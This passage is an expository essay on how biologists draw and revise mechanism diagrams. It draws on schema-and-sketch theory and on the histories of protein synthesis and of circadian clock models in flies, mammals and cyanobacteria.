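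These results don't show which of the possible meanings readers have in mind. Heiser and Tversky intended their arrows to show the order of events, but they counted statements about both motion and causes as functional, and found no further differences when they separated the two. The devices were also familiar kinds of machine, in which parts visibly push on other parts. Readers have far fewer clues to the meaning of an arrow between two proteins. Heiser and Tversky remark that in many scientific diagrams the context does not make clear what the arrows mean.

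For *Arrows in Biology*, Wright, Cardenas and colleagues (2018) examined all 1,214 figures in an introductory biology textbook and found arrows in 632 of them (52%). The arrows stood for many different things, and their style was a poor guide to their meaning. Arrows were used just as inconsistently in a smaller sample from a second textbook, with 230 arrows in 86 figures. The researchers also interviewed undergraduates, who were confused by the arrows in textbook figures on topics such as gene expression and ATP synthesis. Few arrow styles had a clear meaning to people who saw them outside a figure, and illustrators did not always use even those few as students expected.

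Readers have to learn some conventions. *Ten simple rules for designing graphical abstracts* mentions the bent arrow that geneticists use to mark where transcription starts, and Genes to Genomes' *Pointing to problems with textbook arrows* describes a "bouncing" arrow that means a protein has gained a phosphate group. Experts probably manage well enough with such arrows because they already know what the molecules do. That knowledge makes it hard for them to notice when a diagram depends on something its readers don't know.

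### When a circle misleads

A diagram's overall shape can suggest something false even when all its parts are familiar. A typical life cycle diagram shows a frog's egg, then a tadpole, then an adult, with an arrow from the adult back to the egg. In *Life Spirals*, Sidzinska, Wallis and Hoffman (2025) argue that this implies that frogs are immortal. If each arrow means that an animal develops into the next stage, the last one means that an adult turns back into an egg. They cite a survey by David Menendez and colleagues of several hundred life cycle diagrams, in which 81% were circular and 99% of the circular ones formed a closed loop.

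Sidzinska and colleagues argue that a frog life cycle diagram should show death even if everybody knows frogs die, because a teaching diagram shouldn't depend on students already knowing what it is supposed to teach. They also say the arrow from adult to egg is wrong, since no animal passes through a stage between the two. They propose a spiral in which solid arrows show development, dashed arrows show reproduction, each generation has its own number and colour, and a skull and crossbones marks death.

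There is some evidence that layout affects learning. In a 2024 study by Jennifer Landin and Abigail Cozart, students who saw a life cycle drawn in a line answered questions about survival and about variation between generations better than those who saw it in a circle. Students also gave more correct answers about ecology and evolution when the diagram showed several offspring. These results support the complaint about circles more than they support the spiral, which Sidzinska and colleagues say still needs an experimental test.

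The criticism that a frog life-cycle diagram implies immortality is probably too strong if the pictures stand for stages rather than one particular frog. Adults give rise to eggs, and eggs to adults, for as long as the species lasts. Diagrams of the circadian clock rely on the same reading. The PER molecules a cell makes tonight are new, and most of those that blocked the gene yesterday have broken down, yet biologists draw one oval for both and close the loop. This rarely misleads anyone, because nobody studying the clock cares what happens to a single PER molecule. But the difference between a parent frog and its offspring is much of what a student is supposed to learn from the life cycle.

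## Abstract schemas, incomplete sketches and marked gaps

A biologist can leave a detail out of a diagram because readers could look it up or because nobody knows it, and the two diagrams may look the same. Machamer and colleagues call the first a mechanism schema and the second a mechanism sketch. A schema is an abstract description of a type of mechanism that "can be filled with descriptions of known component parts and activities". A sketch is also abstract, but nobody can fill it in yet, because a stage is missing or because nobody can specify one of the parts or activities.

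Their example of a schema comes from James Watson's 1965 textbook of molecular biology:

```
DNA --transcription--> RNA --translation--> protein
```

(Watson also drew an arrow from DNA back to itself, for the copying of DNA.)

The diagram leaves out nearly all the details of how these steps work, but biologists can supply them. DNA and RNA are chains of units called bases, and each has four kinds. A cell makes RNA by matching each base on one strand of the DNA with its partner. It then reads the RNA three bases at a time, and each group of three specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. If the DNA strand reads TACAAA, the RNA reads AUGUUU, and the protein starts with the amino acids methionine and phenylalanine. A biologist can therefore fill in the schema for a particular gene and predict the order of amino acids in its protein.

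### Abstraction and scope

An abstract diagram does not necessarily apply widely. Machamer and colleagues distinguish abstraction, which is how much detail a description omits, from scope, which is the range of cases it fits. Protein synthesis in viruses shows the difference:

| Where it applies | Schema |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly all living things | DNA → RNA → protein |
| Some RNA viruses | RNA → protein |
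| Retroviruses, such as HIV | RNA → DNA → RNA → protein |

All three schemas are equally abstract, because each gives only the names of molecules and their order, but the last two apply only to certain viruses. A very brief description of one cell making one protein would also be abstract but have almost no scope.

A row of names and arrows does not show its scope, and this has caused confusion. Many people know Watson's diagram as the "central dogma" of molecular biology. But *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology* (Cobb, 2017) explains that Crick, who coined the phrase, meant that once sequence information has passed into a protein, it cannot get out again. Crick had always thought that a cell might be able to copy RNA into DNA. When Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered an enzyme that does this, *Nature* published an editorial in 1970 headed "Central dogma reversed".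 The discovery limited the scope of Watson's diagram but did not contradict Crick's claim.

### Where a description can stop

Every part of a mechanism has parts of its own. The opening of a sodium channel is one step in changing a nerve cell's voltage, which is one step in passing a signal to the next cell. Biologists have to stop somewhere, and Machamer and colleagues say that a description "bottoms out" at the parts and activities that a field accepts without asking for a further mechanism. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and at four kinds of activity:

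- Geometrical and mechanical, such as fitting, turning and pushing.
- Electrochemical, such as attracting, repelling and bonding.
- Energetic, such as diffusing from where a substance is concentrated to where it is not.
- Electromagnetic, such as conducting a nerve impulse.

Biologists rarely explain a mechanism down to the quantum physics of a chemical bond, though some future problem might require it. The stopping point depends on the field and the period. Scientists in the seventeenth century explained things mainly by the activities of simple machines, and chemists and physicists later added other kinds of activity. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, argues that the choice is not always arbitrary, because molecules have the sizes, shapes and charges needed to copy DNA or build a protein, unlike anything smaller.

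A description can bottom out without having a gap. A molecular biologist who writes that two bases bond could say more about bonding but doesn't need to. Someone who writes that RNA puts amino acids in order, without knowing how, does leave a gap, because Machamer and colleagues require productive continuity, in which each stage brings about the next with no unexplained step.

So one field may accept a description that another finds full of gaps. The philosopher James Overton objected that the breakdown of sugar in cells would then be a mechanism in molecular biology, a schema in quantum chemistry and a sketch in quantum field theory. Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, replies that schemas and sketches are both descriptions, whereas the mechanism is what happens in the cell. Fields can disagree about whether a description is detailed enough without changing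 what it describes. This seems right, but it means that classifying a diagram as a schema or a sketch requires knowing who will use it.

### Two diagrams of protein synthesis

A mechanism for making proteins has to supply the energy to join amino acids and put them in the right order. In the early 1950s, biochemists were working mostly on the energy and molecular biologists on the order. Machamer and colleagues compare a diagram that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953 with one that Watson drew in February 1954.

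| | Zamecnik, 1953 | Watson, 1954 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts from | Free amino acids | DNA |
| Source of energy | ATP | Not shown |
| Where the protein forms | On microsomes, small particles in the cell | On RNA |
| What orders the amino acids | Not shown | The shapes of holes in the RNA |

Zamecnik's diagram followed his group's experiments closely. *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022) describes how Philip Siekevitz, who worked in Zamecnik's laboratory, ground up rat liver, added a radioactive amino acid and measured how much of it ended up in protein. The mixture needed ATP to make protein. Siekevitz then separated it into fractions in a centrifuge. No fraction could make protein alone, but the microsomes and the leftover liquid together worked as well as the whole mixture. The diagram shows ATP, a radioactive amino acid, enzymes from the liquid,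 and microsomes.

The energy mattered because biochemists disagreed about where it came from. In *An Historical Account of Protein Synthesis, with Current Overtones*, Zamecnik recalled two main possibilities from around 1950. Either the enzymes that break proteins down could also build them by working in reverse, or the cell first attached phosphate to each amino acid to give it the energy to react.

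Zamecnik's diagram doesn't show what puts the amino acids in order. It also omits RNA, although biochemists knew that microsomes contained it. Machamer and colleagues therefore call the diagram an incomplete sketch. In 1999 Zamecnik wrote to them that his group had known since 1944 that it needed to include a role for DNA. So he apparently knew of a problem that his diagram left out, but readers couldn't have learned this from the diagram alone, because it had no box or question mark where the missing step belonged.

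Watson's diagram did include a way to order the amino acids. He adapted it from the physicist George Gamow, who had proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped holes in the DNA double helix. Gamow calculated that the bases around a hole could give it twenty different shapes, which matched the twenty kinds of amino acid. But, as Watson explained in his 1962 Nobel lecture, *RNA in the Synthesis of Proteins*, cells make most of their protein outside the nucleus, away from the DNA. He therefore moved the holes to RNA. Each amino acid would drop into the hole that fitted it, and neighbouring ones would then bond to form the protein.

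This proposal was wrong, but it was a good attempt at a continuous mechanism because it named an activity (fitting) that could produce the order, which also made it possible to criticise. In early 1955 Crick circulated a note asking where a nucleic acid had the knobby, water-repelling surfaces needed to tell valine from leucine and isoleucine, three similar amino acids. Later evidence also counted against the holes. The proportions of the four bases varied greatly between species in DNA but hardly at all in the RNA of ribosomes (the particles in microsomes that build proteins), so it was unlikely that ribosomes had differently shaped holes for each species' proteins.

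Although DNA had no suitable holes, Crick noted that it had a specific pattern of places where hydrogen bonds (weak attractions between molecules) could form. Amino acids have no matching pattern, so he proposed that each one travels on a small "adaptor" molecule that has one, and that a special enzyme joins the two. He had started from an activity and worked out what kind of part was needed to perform it.

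The mechanism biologists eventually established combines the concerns of both fields. Enzymes use energy from ATP to attach each amino acid to a transfer RNA, which is Crick's adaptor. The bases of the transfer RNA form hydrogen bonds with those of messenger RNA, which carries the order copied from DNA. The ribosome holds the RNAs in position while the amino acids join. Watson's diagram, DNA → RNA → protein, kept the same names and arrows, but it was a sketch in 1954 and a schema by 1965.

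### Ways of filling a gap

In *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, Darden and Craver drew general advice on filling gaps from this episode. Darden (2002) developed it into three strategies in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*. She calls them "compiled hindsight" and does not claim that the scientists in her examples consciously used them.

Schema instantiation means filling in an abstract schema for a new case. Darden's *Mechanisms and Models* gives an example from bacteria. A protein called a repressor normally sits on the DNA and keeps the genes for digesting the sugar lactose off. When lactose is present, it binds to the repressor and changes its shape, so the repressor falls off and the genes turn on. To work out how bacteria control the genes for making the amino acid tryptophan, a biologist can remove the details about lactose, which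 leaves a schema in which a small molecule controls a repressor and the repressor controls some genes. But bacteria need to make tryptophan only when they are short of it, so here the small molecule should have the opposite effect. Tryptophan does help its repressor attach to the DNA. Experiments then produced results that this mechanism could not explain, and biologists had to add a second one that had no counterpart in the lactose case.

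A borrowed schema can also hide a gap. Biochemists already had a schema for reactions that need energy, in which enzymes use energy to make an unstable intermediate that then forms the product. Darden says an early hypothesis about protein synthesis followed this schema. The schema had places for reactants, enzymes and energy, but none for something that sets the order of the amino acids without being used up. This may partly explain why Zamecnik's diagram had no such place either.

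In modular subassembly, a biologist builds a possible mechanism from kinds of component already known from elsewhere, such as receptors or repressors. The discovery of reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, gave biologists a new component to try. In 1988 John Cairns and his colleagues reported that bacteria seemed to produce more useful mutations when their environment challenged them. One mechanism they suggested was that a bacterium makes varied RNA copies of a gene, somehow detects which copy works best, and uses reverse transcriptase to copy it back into its DNA. The enzyme filled one gap in the mechanism, but nobody ever explained how the bacterium would detect the best copy. Later research found that reverse transcriptase played no role.

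The remaining strategy, forward and backward chaining, works one stage at a time. In forward chaining, a biologist considers what the known parts could do next. Watson and Crick could see from their structure for DNA, in which each base pairs with a particular partner, that the two strands might separate and each serve as a pattern for a new one. Backward chaining starts from the end and infers what came before. The amino acids in a finished protein are held together by strong bonds, which take energy to form, so the step before should contain an amino acid in a high-energy state. Zamecnik and his colleague Mahlon Hoagland found such an intermediate and, to their surprise, RNA with it. Darden thinks chaining can help even with a feedback loop, because a biologist can start from any stage.

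On Darden's account, the molecular biologists reasoned forward from DNA while the biochemists reasoned backward from protein, and they met in the middle. Zamecnik similarly compared the two groups to teams building a railway towards each other. Fry gives a less tidy history, in which Hoagland and Zamecnik had no guiding theory and took the protein-making system apart by experiment, without knowing about Crick's adaptor. At a conference in June 1956, Zamecnik left before Crick spoke about the adaptor, and Crick seems to have either missed Zamecnik's talk or not seen what it implied. When Crick heard about transfer RNA, he did not at first identify it as his adaptor, because he had imagined something smaller.

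Fry probably goes slightly too far in saying that the biochemists had no guiding theory, since a high-energy intermediate was one of the possibilities Zamecnik remembered from 1950. But Fry's account suggests that reasoning from one stage to the next was less important than Darden's summary implies. Nothing in the biochemists' own reasoning led them to expect RNA, and they found it because they had a working system they could take apart.

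### Schemas as hypotheses

Stinson argues that, on Machamer and colleagues' account, biologists can make a schema without completely understanding the mechanism. Machamer and colleagues themselves call the proposal about holes in RNA a schema, although it was false. Because they introduced schemas by contrast with sketches, many readers came to what Stinson considers a misreading, that biologists can make a schema only by removing detail from a mechanism they already understand completely.

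Darden classifies the components of a diagram as black boxes (neither the component nor its function is known), grey boxes (the function is known or conjectured, but not what performs it) and glass boxes (good evidence supports the component). Crick's adaptor was a grey box until researchers found transfer RNA. In 2002 Darden wrote that a schema has black boxes that researchers fill in piece by piece, but in 2008 she wrote that a schema consists of glass boxes.

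Stinson solves this by accepting both uses. A schema that succeeds in one case can serve as a template for others, where it is again only a hypothesis. For example, the repressor schema was well supported for lactose but had no evidence yet for tryptophan when someone first tried it there. *Back to the cradle* (Stinson 2017) traces the idea to the psychologist Jean Piaget, whom Machamer had mentioned as its inspiration. In Piaget's theory, a child's schemata hold what the child already knows and also serve as templates for new experiences.

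Stinson also argues that this account of mechanisms leaves room for abstraction in explanations. The broad features that a schema shows are often among those that most affect the outcome. Someone who asks how a change in DNA can alter a protein needs to know that RNA carries the order of the bases from one to the other, but may not need to know how a ribosome is built. She accepts that a schema may need finer detail to explain something adequately, and how much detail an explanation needs is itself disputed.

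Her interpretation fits the texts better than the one she criticises, but it means readers can no longer infer from the word "schema" whether there is evidence for a diagram in the case at hand.

### Words that hide gaps

A black box or a question mark shows that something is missing. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, worries more about gaps that people cover with what he calls filler terms, such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent", which indicate that something happens without specifying what. These terms do no harm if everyone treats them as placeholders, or if someone can replace them with a known activity. A biologist who says that DNA "codes" for a protein can explain the process in terms of bases, messenger RNA and transfer RNA. But if "encode" means only that some unknown process occurs, and people forget this, they have an illusion of understanding.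 Craver reports that neuroscientists often dismiss people who produce such models as "boxologists".

The words on Craver's list are verbs, which diagrams usually show as arrows. Stinson therefore extends Darden's classification of boxes to arrows, which can also be black, grey or glass. She also notes that Darden has no type of box for a part that researchers know is necessary without knowing what it does. The gene *VIP*, which mouse brain cells need to stay synchronised, was such a part.

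A noun in a diagram can also hide a gap. "RNA" in Watson's 1954 diagram covered what turned out to be three kinds of molecule with different functions. Biologists at the time knew mainly about the RNA in ribosomes, and most assumed that it carried the order of the amino acids. Fry notes that nobody in the 1950s was looking for messenger RNA. The diagram already had "RNA" in the place where messenger RNA belonged, so it gave biologists no reason to look for another molecule.

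A few extra words can show that a mechanism may have missing parts. Hardin, Hall and Rosbash allowed that PER might inhibit its own production only indirectly, so there might be other parts in between. Later diagrams of the clock used question marks for the same purpose.

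## Revising the diagram as evidence comes in

When Hardin, Hall and Rosbash drew their feedback loop in 1990, they were confident that PER reduced its own production, but they did not know where the feedback started or where it acted. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe the possibilities that their diagram left open. The feedback could start from PER itself, from another substance that PER helps to make, or from some behaviour of the fly that depends on PER. It could act on the transcription of *per* or on the translation of its mRNA. That makes six possible routes, each of which would lower the production of the protein. (Blocking translation would not by itself make the mRNA rise and fall, so the routes through translation fitted the measurements less well.)

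Over the next decade, biologists found that PER itself returns to the nucleus, paired with another protein, Timeless (TIM), and inhibits transcription. PER and TIM act on two other proteins, CLOCK (CLK) and CYCLE (CYC), which would otherwise keep PER's gene active. Neither PER nor TIM has a region that binds to DNA, so PER can't turn its gene off by binding to it directly, as the lactose repressor does with genes in bacteria.

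In 2001 Harmer, Panda and Kay drew all these steps without question marks, but they put new question marks in two other places. The first was at the gene *clk*. The level of CLK, unlike that of CYC, rises and falls every day, which suggested that a second feedback loop controlled *clk*, but nobody knew what bound to the gene's promoter. This question mark could not have appeared in 1990, because biologists had not yet discovered *clk*. The second was at the link between the clock and the other genes it controlled in the fly, because nobody knew how that control worked.

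### Finding a place for CRY

Research on mammals followed a similar course, which *Mechanistic Diagrams as Search Organizers* (Burnston, 2013) traces through a series of published diagrams. Jay Dunlap's 1999 review of the mammalian clock included a diagram that showed CLOCK and BMAL1 binding to the E-boxes of the *Per* genes and activating them. The cell then made PER proteins outside the nucleus, and these returned to block CLOCK and BMAL1. PER probably did this with a partner protein. In flies the partner was TIM, but nobody was sure what it was in mammals, so Dunlap marked it with a question mark.

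Biologists later filled that place with cryptochrome (CRY), a protein they already knew. Mammals have two *Cryptochrome* genes, *Cry1* and *Cry2*, which are related to a fly gene whose protein detects light for the clock, so the mammalian proteins seemed likely to detect light too. But manipulating the genes did not stop light from setting the animals' rhythms, so their function was unclear, and Dunlap left them out of his diagram. In the same year, van der Horst and colleagues reported that mice without one of the genes had rhythms of abnormal length, and that mice without both had no rhythm. If CRY only detected light, removing it should not have stopped a rhythm that continues in darkness.

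Kume and colleagues then proposed that CRY belonged at Dunlap's question mark. Dunlap's diagram implied several things about whatever protein belonged there, and their experiments showed that CRY fitted:

- The amount of CRY in a cell depends on a working *Clock* gene, as it should if CLOCK drives production of its own inhibitors.
- CRY can stop CLOCK and BMAL1 from activating genes.
- CRY pairs with PER, and the two enter the nucleus together.

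In 2004, Phillip Lowrey and Joseph Takahashi published what became a standard diagram, which no longer had the question mark. It showed a PER–CRY pair binding to CLOCK and BMAL1 while they were bound to the E-box. It also added a loop in which a gene called *Rev-erb* helps to control *Bmal1*.

### What PER does

Drawing PER and CRY as a pair left open which of them did the inhibiting. In 2000 Shearman, Sriram and colleagues had already reported in *Science* that CRY inhibits CLOCK and BMAL1 by direct contact and does not need PER. This finding was consistent with the 2004 diagram, since CRY could be the active half of the pair, but the diagram did not show it. According to *Interaction of circadian clock proteins PER2 and CRY with BMAL1 and CLOCK*, the usual view was that CRY was a strong inhibitor and PER a mild one.

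Most of the evidence for the standard diagram came from genetics and cell biology. Deleting a gene, as with *VIP* in mice, could show that its protein mattered, but not which molecules that protein bound. Ye, Selby and colleagues (2011), in *Biochemical Analysis of the Canonical Model for the Mammalian Circadian Clock*, therefore purified the core clock proteins and tested which of them bind to each other. They also used chromatin immunoprecipitation, which isolates pieces of DNA from cells together with the proteins attached to them. This method had become common in clock research only in the mid-2000s, so the biologists who first worked out the loop had no comparable way to see which proteins were bound to the E-box.

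CRY bound stably to CLOCK and BMAL1 on the E-box without PER. PER could bind to CLOCK and BMAL1 only when they were not on DNA, and it interfered with the binding of CRY. Ye and colleagues drew a new diagram in which CRY acts alone on the E-box and PER may have a role in the *Rev-erb* loop instead.

The interference was the hardest result to fit in, because a protein that gets in the way of an inhibitor ought to raise a gene's activity. *A Positive Role for PERIOD in Mammalian Circadian Gene Expression (2014)* proposed something like this, arguing that PER has an entirely different function from the one in the usual model. But *Decoupling PER phosphorylation, stability and rhythmic expression from circadian clock function* points out that the genetic evidence still indicates PER proteins are the main inhibitors in the loop, which makes it difficult to treat PER as mainly an activator.

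There is another way to read the interference. CRY would also lose its place on the E-box if PER caused CLOCK and BMAL1 to leave the DNA altogether, and in that case PER would be turning the gene off. *Quantification of protein abundance and interaction defines a mechanism for operation* describes a current model of this kind, in which PER and CRY join with an enzyme called CK1 and help to remove CLOCK and BMAL1 from DNA. *Circadian clock, carcinogenesis, chronochemotherapy connections* follows the proteins through the day in mouse liver. Together the two accounts give roughly this sequence:

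| Time | What the proteins do | The gene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the day | CRY sits with CLOCK and BMAL1 on the E-box and blocks them | Off |
| Middle of the day | There is little CRY, so CLOCK and BMAL1 work freely | On |
| Early evening | PER accumulates but has too little CRY to work with | PER cannot yet turn it off |
| Night | PER and CRY are both plentiful and remove CLOCK and BMAL1 from the DNA | Off |

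There seem to be two kinds of inhibition at different times, one by CRY alone and one by PER and CRY together. Biologists have also found CRY1 on the DNA in two phases, a small one at night with PER and a larger one around dawn without it. A diagram with one inhibiting line from a PER–CRY pair can't show this, and neither can one that only takes PER off the E-box.

Later work has therefore settled that CRY can inhibit without PER, and has given good evidence that PER needs CRY in cells. Exactly how PER does its part is still unsettled, and *Decoupling PER phosphorylation, stability and rhythmic expression from circadian clock function* calls it "not well understood". Results from test tubes and from living animals sometimes conflict. Newborn mice lacking both *Cry* genes can still show rhythms in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, so some feedback may not depend on CRY. The two CRY proteins also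 differ, though most diagrams draw a single oval for both. *An evolutionary hotspot defines functional differences between CRYPTOCHROMES* reports that CRY2 binds CLOCK and BMAL1 more weakly than CRY1 does, and that one of the PER proteins strengthens CRY2's binding. In the 2011 experiments, by contrast, PER weakened the binding of CRY.

### A clock in a test tube

All these revisions kept the basic idea from 1990, that a clock runs because proteins inhibit their own genes. Research on cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, called that idea into question. Biologists did not show that these bacteria have circadian rhythms until the early 1990s. By 1998 Ishiura and colleagues had found three genes that the rhythm needs, *kaiA*, *kaiB* and *kaiC*, and proposed a feedback loop like the one in flies and mice.

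The researchers had four kinds of evidence. Mutations that altered the clock were in the *kai* genes, the activity of those genes rose and fell daily, the mutations changed the timing of that activity, and the rhythm disappeared when they inactivated any one of the genes or made it overactive.

Sheredos and Bechtel, in *Imagining Mechanisms with Diagrams*, examine the diagram accompanying this proposal. The genes are on the right and the Kai proteins on the left. Arrows in one direction show transcription and translation, and arrows in the other show feedback. A hatched box around the proteins marks a part of the loop that nobody understood, not a compartment in the cell. The letters X and Y stand for unidentified clock components, and α and β for unidentified proteins that bind to DNA. Ishiura and colleagues had no direct evidence for these parts, but included them because a feedback loop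 like the one in flies would need something in each of those places.

Two years later Hideo Iwasaki and Takao Kondo, who had both worked on the first diagram, published another. They could now say how the Kai proteins interact. KaiC attaches phosphate groups to itself, KaiA speeds this up, and KaiB slows it down and helps KaiC lose the phosphate groups. Iwasaki and Kondo kept the gene feedback in the new diagram and added several newly discovered proteins.

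In 2005, Kondo's group published two papers that undermined both diagrams. In one, Tomita and colleagues kept the bacteria in darkness or gave them drugs that block transcription or translation. The cells made no new protein but still had a circadian rhythm. In the other, Nakajima and colleagues mixed the three Kai proteins with ATP in a test tube, with no genes, and KaiC gained and lost phosphate groups in a cycle of about 24 hours.

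The earlier evidence was sound, but it also fits a clock made only of proteins. Such a clock would stop if it lost one of its proteins, and a mutation in a *kai* gene could change its speed. Since the clock controls nearly all the genes in the cell, including *kaiB* and *kaiC*, the activity of those two genes would follow its rhythm even if it didn't make the clock run. The same doubt applied to the fly in 1990, because a rhythm in *per* mRNA that changes with the fly's behaviour could also be an effect of another clock.

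The test-tube experiment disproved the general claim that a circadian clock needs gene feedback. Flies and mice may still need it, since their clocks use different proteins. Gene feedback may also play a role in cyanobacteria, and *Revealing a Two-Loop Transcriptional Feedback Mechanism in the Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock* describes such feedback alongside the three-protein clock. Biologists now widely think that many organisms, including animals, have protein cycles of this kind in addition to gene feedback.

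Sheredos and Bechtel argue that the 1998 diagram was a success of a sort even though it was wrong about what drives the rhythm. They say it combined the known facts into a mechanism that could have produced the rhythm, and showed which parts were open to further guesses. They describe research as closing off some of these guesses and opening others. Many wrong diagrams would meet this standard, but it is reasonable here because one of the question marks in the hatched box followed the word "Interactions", and interactions among the Kai proteins turned out to keep time.

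The new finding also left biologists with a problem that the old diagram did not have. KaiC can carry a phosphate group at two places, known as S and T, and it goes through four states in a fixed order:

```
neither --> T only --> both --> S only --> neither
```

Each of these chemical steps can also run backwards. Without something to drive the cycle in one direction, the mixture would settle into a steady blend of all four states and stop keeping time. Two groups proposed different solutions in 2007. Mori and colleagues drew KaiC gaining phosphate, binding KaiB, and then changing into a shape that favours losing phosphate, though there was little evidence for this change. Rust and colleagues, who had discovered the order of the four states, proposed that KaiA drives KaiC to gain phosphate until enough of the S-only form has built up. KaiB then binds to that form, and together they bind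 KaiA and stop it acting on KaiC, so KaiC loses its phosphate. The second proposal soon gained wide acceptance.

### Diagrams as guides to a search

To explain why a diagram would help researchers find the next experiment, Burnston borrows from psychologists who describe problem-solving as a search through a "space" of possibilities. In 1988 David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar asked people to work out what one command did in a robot's programming language. People had to search both the command's possible functions and the programs they could run to test their guesses. Klahr and Dunbar controlled both sets of possibilities by choosing what to tell people and what the language could do.

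On Burnston's account, biologists search a conceptual space of what they know or believe about the parts of a system, and an experimental space of the manipulations and measurements they can carry out. A mechanism diagram gives them a third space, on paper, that connects the two. Its shapes and arrows limit which ideas are worth considering, and biologists can use each arrow to find something to measure or interfere with. For instance, the question mark in Dunlap's diagram connected the belief that PER has a partner with possible tests of whether a candidate binds PER, enters the nucleus with it and inhibits CLOCK.

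His simplest example is a diagram that Welsh and colleagues drew in 1986, with an arrow from a circle for the clock's signal to a box for waking, and another from there to a box for the start of activity. They labelled the first delay *w* and the second *a*. They then recorded when mice on a fixed light schedule woke up and when they became active.

The drawing has a consequence that is easy to test. If the two delays vary independently, their variances add:

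```
variance of (w + a) = variance of w + variance of a
```

The start of activity should then vary from day to day at least as much as the time of waking. But Welsh and colleagues found that activity started at about the same time each day, even though the time of waking varied.

They kept the diagram and considered two explanations. One was that the delays compensate for each other. A mouse that wakes ten minutes late might, for example, be better prepared and start running ten minutes sooner after waking. The other was that the clock controls activity directly and affects waking only indirectly, which would require different arrows. Both suggested changing when the animals could be active. In a separate experiment, some of the same researchers limited the hours in which animals could use a running wheel and found that this shifted the clock. Biologists then widely adopted the idea of a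 feedback signal from activity to the clock. (So the route through behaviour in the 1990 fly diagram was not as strange as it may look, although shifting a clock is different from making it run.)

This example supports Burnston's claim that a diagram can be useful in research before anyone thinks it is right or complete. He adds that a diagram can coordinate people with different skills. The 2011 experiments on PER and CRY used methods that many clock researchers did not have, but they targeted a step in the standard diagram that all of them knew. When Ye and colleagues put their results into a new diagram, other researchers could see which part of the old one to replace.

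The historical cases don't show how much the diagrams themselves contributed to this reasoning. Burnston thinks it is clear that Kume and colleagues worked from the model in Dunlap's diagram, and they cited Dunlap's review several times. But the review also explained the model in words, so a reader could have got the idea of a missing partner from the text. Burnston doesn't claim that all such reasoning requires diagrams, and he accepts that being able to tell the history this way doesn't prove the theory. He suggests tracking people's eyes as they use a mechanism diagram. In one eye-tracking study, Mike Stieff and colleagues found that where people looked while solving a problem with a diagram, a graph and an equation depended on their education.

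If diagrams organise a search, they can presumably also keep people from looking elsewhere. A biologist who used the 1998 cyanobacterial diagram as a guide would have looked for α and β, the proteins supposed to bind to DNA, and would have had no particular reason to try removing the DNA. Similarly, the standard mammalian diagram continued to show PER and CRY as a pair after there was evidence that CRY could inhibit alone. Burnston says little about this, though it follows from his point that diagrams limit which possibilities people consider.

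### One figure over four months

Drafts of a single figure show smaller revisions than published diagrams do, because published diagrams are usually years apart and often come from different laboratories. For *Constructing Diagrams to Understand Phenomena and Mechanisms*, Sheredos and Bechtel obtained dated drafts of the text and figures of two papers from one laboratory that studies the cyanobacterial clock.

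The first paper, by Paddock and colleagues (2013), was about how the clock controls other genes. Genes with Class 1 promoters are most active around dusk, and those with Class 2 promoters around dawn. (Sheredos and Bechtel reverse these times, but *kaiB* and *kaiC*, their example of Class 1, peak around dusk.) The Kai proteins cannot act on genes directly. Biologists already knew of one route, from KaiC through the protein SasA to the protein RpaA, which does act on genes, but they did not know which of KaiC's four states sends the signal.

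When Paddock and colleagues removed KaiC, Class 1 promoter activity was constantly high and Class 2 activity constantly low. They then added one of four altered versions of KaiC, each of which imitates one state and cannot move on to the next, in effect stopping the cell's clock at one time of day. They measured activity by linking the promoters to an enzyme that produces light. Only the version that imitates the S-only state, which is most common around the middle of the night, changed the activity, lowering Class 1 and raising Class 2.

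But this version of KaiC had no effect on the route through SasA and RpaA. To find out how RpaA fitted in, the researchers compared cells without one or both proteins:

| Cells without | Class 1 promoters | Class 2 promoters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KaiC | Constantly high | Constantly low |
| RpaA | Constantly low | Constantly high |
| Both | Constantly high | Constantly low |

Cells that lack both proteins behave like cells that lack only KaiC. Losing RpaA therefore matters only when KaiC is present, which suggests that RpaA normally holds back something that KaiC does. Since KaiC still makes a difference in cells without RpaA, it must have another way to affect the genes. Paddock and colleagues concluded that there were two opposing routes.

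Drawing this took them from December 2012 to April 2013:

- The draft of 4 December shows all four states of KaiC, with lines from the S-only state to one promoter of each class. RpaA is missing.
- By 11 January they had removed the three states that had no effect and put a plain circle in place of the cycle. RpaA is still missing.
- In March they added RpaA, and the other three states came back, presumably because the route through RpaA might start from one of them. They drew seven variants of this version, which became very complicated.
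- On 11 April they removed the separate states again. One circle now stood for KaiC's cycle and another for RpaA's, and they drew the whole arrangement twice, once for each class of promoter.

The March drafts tried to show both classes with a single measure of output, the difference between a promoter's activity in a given cell and its activity in a cell without KaiC. This measure counts a fall in Class 1 and a rise in Class 2 as the same change. With it, the researchers could show that the S-only state affects the genes without knowing how, but they could not show what RpaA does to each class. In the April version, which went into the published paper with minor changes, RpaA opposes KaiC's effect on both classes and also activates Class 1 promoters directly.

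Later accounts have changed this picture. According to *In vitro reconstitution of biological oscillators*, two enzymes with opposite effects, SasA and CikA, pass on KaiC's state by changing RpaA's phosphorylation. *Homologs of Circadian Clock Proteins Impact the Metabolic Switch* adds that phosphorylated RpaA represses dawn-peaking genes and activates dusk-peaking ones, and that cells without RpaA get stuck in a dawn-like state. That matches the second row of the table. If the S-only state also works through RpaA, by way of CikA, a second route may be unnecessary. But then KaiC should make no difference in a cell without RpaA, which would leave the third row unexplained.

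### A figure that needed more detail

The other paper, by Cohen and colleagues (2014), reported a new phenomenon. KaiA and KaiC are spread throughout the cell during the day, but at night they gather at one end with KaiB and CikA. The team had largely finished the supporting graphs and images before starting on a summary diagram in March 2014.

The first draft, dated 7 March, included three pictures copied from elsewhere and a panel of notes on questions the diagram might address, including whether the movement is related to how light sets the clock, or to the respiratory enzymes, which also move to the ends of the cell in low light. The drawing itself addressed none of these questions. It showed one cell, divided diagonally into day and night, with only two of KaiC's four states.

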